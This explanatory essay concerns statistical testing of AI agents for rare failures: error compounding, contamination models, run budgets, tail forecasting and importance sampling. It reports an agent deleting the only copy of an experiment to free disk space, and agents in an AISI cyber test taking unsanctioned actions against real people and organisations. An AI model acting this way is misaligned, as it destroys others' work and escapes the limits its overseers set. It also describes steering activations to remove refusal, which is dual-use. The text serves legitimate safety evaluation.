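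## How does an earlier step make a later failure likely?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes a software agent that ran out of disk space while building a project, cleared the largest directory it could find and carried on. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved. The agent had no reason to delete anything until the disk was full, so the harmful deletion depended on what had happened before it.

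A failure caused by a full disk is path-dependent only if the disk fills because of something the agent did in some runs and not others. If it fills only in runs where the agent has downloaded a large dataset, two runs at the same step can have very different hazards. If every run writes about the same amount at each step, the disk fills at about the same point in all of them, and the hazard rises with the step number alone.

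A tester can separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of a run's length by keeping the task and step number fixed, changing only what happened earlier, and comparing what the model does next. Failure counts at each step can't separate the two, because longer runs have usually accumulated more mistakes.

### Inserting errors into a model's history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports an experiment of this kind on a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

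Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall wasn't just earlier errors carried forward. Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the fall.

The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The task and turn number stayed the same, so the inserted errors must have caused this further drop. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

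Larger models did better than smaller ones in long conversations, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but also got worse as the share of errors in it rose. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

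The versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering resisted the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that this training rewards correct answers over plausible continuations of the text. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn afresh. Their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Hiding older turns also reduced the effect in the ordinary models.

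It is unclear how far this resistance extends to agents. A model adding numbers can ignore its earlier answers because all the words it needs are still in the conversation. But a software agent at call 150 has to work with the files it wrote at call 40, and a wrong file can cause trouble even if seeing earlier mistakes has little effect on the model. The experiment isolates the effect of errors in the text, but the deletion in the running example could just as well depend on a changed environment.

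There is some experimental evidence on errors that spread by other routes. Wang and colleagues cite a study that inserted faults into messages between cooperating agents in 29,000 runs. Systems where the agents communicated as equals still completed 53% of their tasks. Systems that passed messages along a chain or down a hierarchy completed about 3%, because the agents had no other way to get the correct information.

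### Mistakes that come in clusters

Most other evidence comes from unaltered runs. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any tool outside this list counted as a deviation. The analysis covered cases where the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task, so differences in overall ability or task difficulty can't explain the different outcomes.

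After a deviating call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 25.2), compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and accounts for some runs containing more deviations than others.

Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, and Wang and colleagues accept it as support for a causal claim. But Lee didn't alter any histories. Part of the clustering may instead occur because an agent that opens an unusual application often needs several calls to finish its work there. Using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and the effect was nearly as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7). Lee proposes a better test, which is to copy a run when drift becomes detectable, steer one copy back towards the usual tools, and let the other continue unchanged.

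*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used labels marking each step as correct or incorrect, so it comes closer to measuring how often one error follows another. In software-engineering runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In command-line runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Differences between runs could produce such a large jump even if one error did not make the next more likely. Suppose that 12% of runs are on tasks so confusing that the agent gets 40% of steps wrong, at random and regardless of what it did before. In the other 88%, it never makes a mistake. Across all runs, the next step would be wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, which is almost exactly the pattern in the software-engineering runs.

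Real runs are surely not divided so neatly, and the study has other evidence that errors spread. Language models sorted 6,967 mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. However, a run's first mistake can't be a consequence of an earlier one, so some fall would be expected under almost any explanation. The models also had to judge what caused each mistake by reading the log, without being able to repeat the run.

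### Errors enter early and agents seldom notice

An early error is more dangerous if the agent fails to notice it. In the same study, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made an identifiable first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, they never acknowledged the mistake. When they did, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. They caught their first mistake without such a message in about one run in seven. The paper calls its findings on recovery and self-detection directional because they rest on smaller samples than its other results.

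Whether an early mistake leads to failure seems to depend more on the environment than on whether the agent notices the mistake. Software-engineering agents missed their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of cases, because failing tests exposed the problem. Agents at a command line noticed their mistakes more often but solved only 19% of the tasks. A tester whose simulated environment returns clearer error messages than the real one may therefore underestimate how often early mistakes lead to harm.

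Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from a collection called Who&When, that fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. In 72% of all the failed runs, something in the log had contradicted the error before the end, such as a search result that didn't match what an agent believed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

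Even when an agent or tool flagged a problem, the response never fully removed the faulty belief or plan. Agents usually changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, then got stuck in a slightly different way.

Claude, a language model, did all of this annotation, with a separate instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often human annotators would agree with it, but they compared its answers with the steps people had earlier marked as decisive in the Who&When runs. Claude's step was within one step of the human-marked step in 59% of cases. Claude chose an earlier step in 37 of the 88 runs and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is to be expected, because an early false assumption may do no damage until a later step relies on it.

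The 18% figure is low partly because the study's annotator looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. Failing runs can also grow longer as the agent repeats itself, which makes the fault look earlier as a share of the run. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of a task that should take 20 steps, then repeats itself until step 80, the fault appears 6% of the way through instead of 25%. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often similar early faults are harmless.

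Lee's results are compatible with those above if errors usually occur early and become visible late. The tools used by successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable up to the halfway point and clearly diverged only near the end. Lee concludes that failures build up gradually and don't result from one early wrong turn. But a list of tool names can't reveal a false assumption or a wrong file path. An agent could misread the task at step 3, use the usual tools for a while, and only later start behaving strangely because of the misreading.

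### A claim of sudden collapse

Agents may also make errors more easily once they have too much to track. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, argue that agents fail abruptly rather than gradually once this load passes a critical point. They tested agents in three simulated environments: one with objects to move between rooms, one with locked doors and keys, and one with tools that needed each other's outputs. They varied how many facts the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on, and ran each combination 100 times, with up to 40 steps per run.

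In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5 and always failed at 20 or above. A finer scan put its critical point at about 14. The critical point was about 19 for GPT-4o mini and about 10 for Llama-3 70B.

Song and Cai also compared the agent's written record of the world with the real state at each step. In 71% to 78% of the collapsed runs they examined near the critical point, the record became seriously inaccurate before the agent attempted its first impossible action. The median gap was two steps. For Haiku in the puzzle, the record's accuracy fell on average from 84% three steps before the first impossible action to 39% at the time of that action.

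This order of events fits the idea that an agent first loses track and then acts on false beliefs. But the experiment changed the task, not the history, so it can't show that the inaccurate record caused the bad action, since a heavy load could have caused both.

The sharp drop is also less surprising than it sounds, because errors compound over 40 steps. If every step must succeed, lowering the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 95% cuts the completion rate from 96% to 13%, so a steady decline in reliability can look like a sudden collapse in the final score. Song and Cai also chose the puzzle as their main environment partly because a pilot test showed a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring settings. The useful result for testers is that an agent's record of its situation may go wrong shortly before its actions do, which can serve as a warning sign.

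### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues model the spread of errors by treating a run as always being in one of three states. A *clean* run contains no uncorrected error. A *contaminated* run contains one but hasn't yet failed. A *failed* run stays failed. At each step, a clean run either becomes contaminated, with probability q, or stays clean, so it can't fail without first becoming contaminated. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise remains contaminated.

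The expected numbers of clean and contaminated runs, C and X, therefore change from one step to the next as follows:

C′ = (1 − q)C + rX

X′ = qC + (1 − r − b)X

If all runs start clean, the share that survive N steps is C + X after applying these equations N times, divided by the starting number of runs. The table uses illustrative per-step rates for contamination (q = 0.001) and for failure once contaminated (b = 0.01). Only the recovery rate changes between rows.

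| Recovery rate per step | Survive 10 steps | Survive 100 steps | Survive 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.96% | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| 1% | 99.96% | 97.3% | 62.9% |
| 10% | 99.97% | 99.2% | 91.5% |

A ten-step test can barely distinguish the three agents, because few runs become contaminated that early and those that do have little time to recover or fail. Over 1,000 steps, one agent fails in 59% of runs and another in less than 9%. The agents make initial errors at the same rate and differ only in how quickly they recover.

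A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b/(b + r). This is 100% with no recovery, 50% when r is 1%, and about 9% when r is 10%. When contamination is rare, the hazard over a long run settles near q × b/(b + r). Wang and colleagues give an example with much higher error rates (q = 0.03 and b = 0.05), in which raising the recovery rate from zero to 25% increases survival at 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

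Recovery also changes how risk grows with the length of a run. Without recovery, a failure requires contamination at one step and a failure at some later step. A run of N steps contains N(N − 1)/2 such pairs of steps, so for very small rates the risk is about qbN²/2. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the risk, whereas a memoryless failure would become only twice as likely. (If a failure needs more than two events in order, its risk grows faster still.)

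In the running example, suppose contamination means obtaining elevated permissions. The agent has a five in a million chance of obtaining them at each call, and once it has them, a one in 100,000 chance per call of deleting the database. If it never gives the permissions up, the chance of a deletion is about one in a million over a run of 200 calls, as the example requires, and about four in a million over 400 calls. If the agent instead has a 10% chance of giving up the permissions at each call, the risk over 200 calls falls to about one in ten million, and doubling the length roughly doubles the risk instead of quadrupling it.

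The same model helps explain why faults seem to occur early. Without recovery, half of the runs that end in deletion obtain their permissions within about the first 59 of the 200 calls, even though the chance of obtaining them is the same at every call. This is because a run that obtains permissions late has fewer calls left in which a deletion can happen. An early median fault among failed runs is therefore weak evidence that agents make more mistakes at the start.

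### Why the average hazard can still fall

In the three-state model, errors make later failures more likely. If every run starts clean and has the same rates, the average hazard is zero at the first step and rises as contaminated runs accumulate. Some of the data on agents, however, suggest an average hazard that falls as runs go on.

Both can be true if runs differ from the start, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs start contaminated because the agent has received a misleading description of the task. The other 800 start clean, and a clean run has a 0.1% chance of becoming contaminated at each step. A contaminated run stays contaminated and has a 5% chance of failing at each step.

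| Step | Clean runs still going | Contaminated runs still going | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 1.0% |
| 21 | 784 | 82 | 0.47% |
| 51 | 761 | 30 | 0.19% |
| 101 | 724 | 16 | 0.11% |

The average hazard in this example falls by almost 90% because the runs that began with an error drop out, even though no individual run becomes safer. A surviving run's hazard can change only if the run becomes contaminated, which raises it from zero to 5%. If all 1,000 runs had started clean, the average would have risen from zero to about 0.06% at step 21 and 0.10% at step 101.

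Real runs do sometimes start contaminated. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault was present before the agents began working on the question. Most often, the agent managing the team had passed on a garbled version of the task or substituted a different one, so the other agents never saw the real question. If many runs start contaminated but recover, the average can also fall because those runs actually become safer.

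At step 101 of the example, the 16 contaminated runs still have a hazard of 5%, far above the average. To see the difference, the tester has to record the suspected dangerous state, such as elevated permissions or a full disk, and calculate the hazard separately for runs with and without it. Runs in that state may also have harder tasks, so a higher hazard among them doesn't prove that the state causes the failures. To check, the tester can copy a clean run at call 100, add elevated permissions to the copy, and continue both versions many times.

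## How many full runs does plain repeated testing need?

A tester who doesn't know which states are dangerous can still run the agent from the start many times and count the failures. The number of runs needed depends on p, the probability of failure per run, and on what the tester wants to learn. The simplest formulas assume runs are independent and all have the same p.

### Three budgets

All n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is the earlier survival formula with runs in place of steps. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for a rare failure, the denominator is about −p, so the tester needs about 3/p runs. In the running example, that is 3 million runs at a cost of $60 million. A tester who stopped after a million runs would have spent $20 million, the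 average cost of finding one failure, and would still have a 37% chance of having seen none.

The same equation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate were above 3/n, then n runs would all pass less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure the limit is 1%, and after 3 million it is one in a million.

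An agent that only just meets the limit, with a true failure rate of one in a million, has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3 million runs without a failure. Even an agent ten times safer passes only 74% of the time. If the test allows one failure, it needs about 4.7 million runs to support the same limit, but the safer agent then passes 92% of the time.

Estimating the rate takes far more runs. The standard error of the observed failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(np) for a rare failure, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Since np is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. In the running example, that is 100 million runs, which would cost $2 billion. The first budget yields three failures on average, for a relative error of 58%.

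| Failure rate per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at $20 per run | Runs for 10% relative error | Cost at $20 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6,000 | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 | 1 million | $20 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $60 million | 100 million | $2 billion |

### Long runs and repeated tasks

The length of a run doesn't appear in these formulas, but it affects how much testing costs and how long it takes. If a single chatbot reply cost one cent to generate and check, 3 million replies would cost $30,000. If each run lasted 22 minutes, like the simulated office task that Wang and colleagues describe, 3 million runs would take about 125 years one after another, or 46 days on a thousand machines.

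More money and computing power can't easily fix the shortage of different long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person an estimated eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. It now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Adding a few long tasks can make a time horizon estimate much more precise. When METR raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR credits the larger task collection for the improvement. Extra short tasks would have helped much less. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes. Those results provide almost no information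 about the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

Testers often make up for having few tasks by running each one several times. METR does six runs per task. But six runs of one task say less about tasks in general than one run each of six tasks, because some tasks are simply harder than others. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs, each on a different task, that would be equally informative:

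n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs and m is the number of runs per task. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task has the same failure probability and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way.

GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours give a rough idea of ρ. The model always solved a third of these tasks and never solved another third. Suppose it solves each of the remaining tasks half the time. The variance of a single run's result is then 1/4, and the variance of the success rates between tasks is 1/6, so ρ is 2/3. If the same ρ applied to METR's 31 longest tasks, six runs of each would give 186 runs but an effective sample size of only 43. A thousand runs of each would raise the effective sample size only to 46.

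The correlation for a rare harmful act may be much smaller and still greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose only one task in a thousand can lead the agent to delete the database, and each run of such a task has a one in a thousand chance of doing so. The average rate is then one in a million, as in the running example. A tester who spreads 3 million runs over 31 randomly chosen tasks has a 97% chance of picking no dangerous task, and will then never see the failure. Here ρ is only about 0.001, but with nearly 97,000 runs per task, the effective sample size is about 31,000, roughly a hundredth of the number of runs.

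To have a 95% chance of seeing the deletion, this tester could run about 4,700 different tasks a thousand times each. That would cost $95 million, compared with $60 million for running 3 million different tasks once each, but writing 4,700 long tasks is at least conceivable. The best compromise depends on how much a new task costs and on how unevenly the risk is spread across tasks, which the tester usually doesn't know.

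### A count from a real test

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

The observed rate is 8.2%. With ten failures, the relative error is about 30%. If the runs were independent and equally risky, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.5% to 14.4%. (This uses the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small counts than adding and subtracting two standard errors.)

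But the runs differed in risk and were not independent. They covered seven models on two simulated networks, and the affected runs all came from two of the models.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to 7% (rule of three) |

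The overall 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model, and would probably have been higher with twice as many runs of Mythos 5.

AISI also reports that the 19 unsanctioned actions it catalogued came mainly from one sustained line of activity, and that one run had influenced later ones. If this dependence made the 122 runs equivalent to about 30 independent ones, the interval around 8.2% would widen to roughly 3% to 23%. The true reduction is unknown, and the usual formula for estimating it is meant for runs that share a task, so it may not suit runs that affect each other.

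An interval can't correct for the conditions of the test. The agents had open internet access, AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The count shows that the behaviour can happen and was not very rare for one model in this set-up, but we can't use it to estimate a rate for ordinary use.

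### Where the argument comes from

Engineers worked out the limits of repeated testing long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the software would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of more than 1.1 million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

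Such a strict requirement can make sense. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a rate of one critical failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser limit could be unacceptable.

Their paper also calculates how likely failures are after a clean test. If the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another s hours is t/(t + s). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting another t hours. The same formula works for runs. If a company tests its agent for 3 million clean runs and customers then start a million runs a day, there is a 25% chance of a failure on the first day and a 50% chance within three days.

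A tester could start with a stronger belief that the system is safe, but would need grounds for it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, the tester needs nearly all the confidence before the test begins. A developer's good record doesn't justify that much confidence. If all ten of a developer's previous products met the requirement, their formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will. The formula assumes the products are alike in the relevant ways, and a new AI model may differ from earlier ones.

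Testers can estimate very low failure rates with fewer runs by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose an agent attempts a deletion in one run in a thousand, and a separate monitor misses one attempt in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, deletions get through once in a million runs. But a confusing situation that leads the agent to attempt a deletion may also make the monitor more likely to miss it. To check, the tester must watch the monitor on attempts the agent really makes. At one attempt per thousand runs, a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss again takes 3 million runs.

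Butler and Finelli make this argument about independently written versions of the same program, which vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true joint rate were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts.

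*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. This is the rule of three, with miles in place of runs. Harder comparisons raise the figure to hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

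A company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, which is an important advantage over testing aircraft or cars. Butler and Finelli assume that a tester can rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the main doubts are then about the simulation and the program that judges the results. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, an automatic judge that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs will produce about a hundred false alarms for every real failure. People can check the alarms, but doing so won't reveal the failures that the judge missed.

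The classical argument also assumes that the system stays the same. If the developer updates the model halfway through 3 million runs, the earlier runs no longer count in full. The argument also applies only when failure-free operation is the sole evidence. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit depends on what other evidence a tester can collect, and they never claimed that one numerical limit applies to every system.

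### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

One source of extra evidence is how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. It measures the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, called the prompt's *elicitation probability*, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the prompt produced one. A thousand prompts may all produce safe answers in a test even though some have a one in a million chance of producing a harmful one and others one in a billion.

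The tester then looks at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-9, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-6. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten shrinks the exponent from -9 to -6, two thirds of its previous size. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10^-4, and one in 100,000 will reach about 10^-2.7, or one in 460. From only 1,000 prompts, the tester can forecast that a much larger deployment will include a prompt that fails fairly often.

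The actual method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. It converts each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fits a straight line

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where one prompt in n scores ψ or higher. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes. It shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line like this. That elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern is an assumption, which Jones and colleagues support by analogy with other regularities in language models and then test.

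For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers.

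The forecasts were useful but rough. For the riskiest prompt, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Increasing the number of test prompts to 1,000 reduced the typical error to a factor of about 20. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

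The aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one harmful answer when every prompt gets one reply, is the closest figure to the failure rate in the running example. Forecasts of this risk from 1,000 prompts for up to 500,000 were again off by a factor of about 20. With an error that large, a forecast of one in a million could mean a true risk anywhere from one in 50,000 to one in 20 million.

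Jones and colleagues made more accurate forecasts on a different kind of test. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action such as seeking power. Their forecasts for the riskiest system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when the probability of a misaligned answer was no higher than 50% for any tested prompt, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

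All of these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small trial release will be representative, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. They didn't test how accurate the forecasts are when the prompts change. The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. The comparisons cover at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the forecasts started from, while a popular model may receive billions. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, since a pattern that holds where failures are common enough to measure may not hold where they are too rare. For example, a few unusual prompts might fail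 for a reason unrelated to the ten highest scores in the test.

The method is also harder to apply to agents, because it requires a failure probability for each task. A model can calculate the probability of one fixed sentence in a single pass, but a deletion at some point in 200 tool calls can happen through countless sequences of commands and replies, so the tester would have to run each task repeatedly. Even for a task that fails once in a thousand runs, an estimate with 10% relative error takes 100,000 runs, or $2 million, and fitting the line requires ten such tasks. Jones and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they measured harmful answers in general instead of one fixed sentence, and had to generate at least 100 answers per prompt. They suggest saving effort by giving up early on prompts unlikely to be among the riskiest, or by importance sampling, which makes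 harmful outputs more common and then corrects for the change.

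## Can testers make failures more common and correct for it?

A developer can alter a model so that it fails far more often than the version customers use. A tester can then estimate the original model's failure rate from the altered model's runs, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it produces. In *importance sampling*, the tester gives each of the altered model's failing runs a weight of p/q, where p is the run's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. A failure that the alteration made a thousand times more likely therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

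### A two-step example

Suppose an agent makes only two choices. At the first, it obtains elevated permissions 1% of the time. At the second, it deletes the database 1% of the time if it has the permissions and 0.01% of the time if it doesn't. The tester alters the agent so that each choice is 50/50.

| Route to a deletion | Original probability, p | Altered probability, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
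| With permissions | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| Without permissions | 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.000396 |

The true failure rate is the sum of the two original probabilities, 0.000199, or about one in 5,000. In 1,000 runs of the altered agent, each route comes up 250 times on average. The weights then add up to 250 × 0.0004 + 250 × 0.000396 = 0.199, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.000199.

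The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as the altered model gives some probability to every failing run that the original model could produce. Yang and colleagues state this condition in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Each route comes up in a share q of the runs and counts p/q each time, so it contributes q × p/q = p, whatever q is.

In this example, 100 runs of the altered agent give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need about 500,000.

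The ideal altered agent would always fail, and would take each route as often as the original agent's own failures do. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate itself, so one run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this agent without already knowing the rate. Real alterations produce some runs that don't fail and some failures that are over-represented, and Yang and colleagues separate the two effects. For N runs,

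(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of altered runs that fail. D is the variance of the failing runs' weights divided by the square of their average, so it is zero when all the weights are equal. If an altered agent failed in 10% of runs and D were zero, 900 runs would give a relative error of 10%. For the agent in the running example, reaching that error would cost $18,000 instead of $2 billion.

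### Confident underestimates

Suppose the alteration makes permissions and the deletions that follow them common, but leaves deletions without permissions at 0.01%. The route without permissions now has an altered probability of 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 and a weight of 1.98, nearly 5,000 times the weight of the other route. In 95% of tests of 1,000 runs, the route without permissions never appears, and the tester estimates a failure rate of about 0.0001, half the true value. In nearly all the other tests it appears once, and the estimate is about ten times too high. Averaged over many tests, the estimates are still correct.

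Testers usually look for such trouble by calculating an effective sample size. For correlated runs, this was the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For weighted runs, the usual formula is

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A hundred runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one run's weight is a hundred times as large as each of the others, the effective sample size drops to about 4, because that run dominates the estimate.

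But the formula only includes weights the tester has seen. In the 95% of tests that miss the second route, all the failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. The tester would report a rate of 0.0001 with a relative error of about 5%. Yang and colleagues warn that unseen routes can make D arbitrarily large while the effective sample size still looks adequate. If the altered agent could never delete anything without permissions, the estimate would stay at half the true rate no matter how many runs the tester did.

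### Why length hurts

The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. At each step, the weight averages 1 over the altered model's choices, but the average squared weight is above 1 whenever the two models differ. If the altered model turns a 50–50 choice into 55–45, the average squared weight is about 1.01.

If the steps are independent and equally tilted, the mean squared weight of a whole run is 1.01 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is 7.3 for 200 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000. In a large sample, the effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by this figure, so 21,000 runs of 1,000 steps would have an effective sample size of about one.

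This calculation includes the weights of runs that don't fail, which the estimate doesn't use. If every tilt pushes towards the failure in the right proportion, failing runs can have similar weights even when the runs are long. But tilts unrelated to the failure vary the weights of failing runs as much as those of other runs, and changing a model's internals usually introduces many such tilts.

Each token counts as a step, because the model makes a choice at each one. If each of the 200 calls in the running example takes 100 tokens, a run has 20,000 tokens, and a mean squared weight of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 10^86 over the run. The mean squared weight per token would have to be under about 1.000115 to keep the total below ten.

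A tester can reduce this problem by altering only a few steps, since a step with unchanged probabilities has a weight of 1. But the tester then needs to know which steps lead towards the failure, and that can be hard to tell from an unfinished run.

### Steering a model's activations

Early work on language models avoided long products by studying a single token. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely next one. They changed the distribution of inputs but not the model. Their method can measure which inputs are dangerous, but not how often one fixed input leads to a rare answer by chance.

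*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied that second kind of risk in five openly available models, the largest being Microsoft's Phi-4. The study used 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, a judge model rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

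To make these answers more common, Angell and colleagues altered the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction while the model writes makes it more likely to comply.

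A strongly steered model gives more harmful answers but resembles the original less, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues used two techniques to limit this. One was to blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, which also ensures that every answer the original could give remains possible. The other was to steer only the first part of an answer and let the original model write the rest, since those remaining tokens each have a weight of 1. An even blend limits each token's weight to 2, but token weights multiply, so the limit for ten tokens is 2^10, or 1,024.

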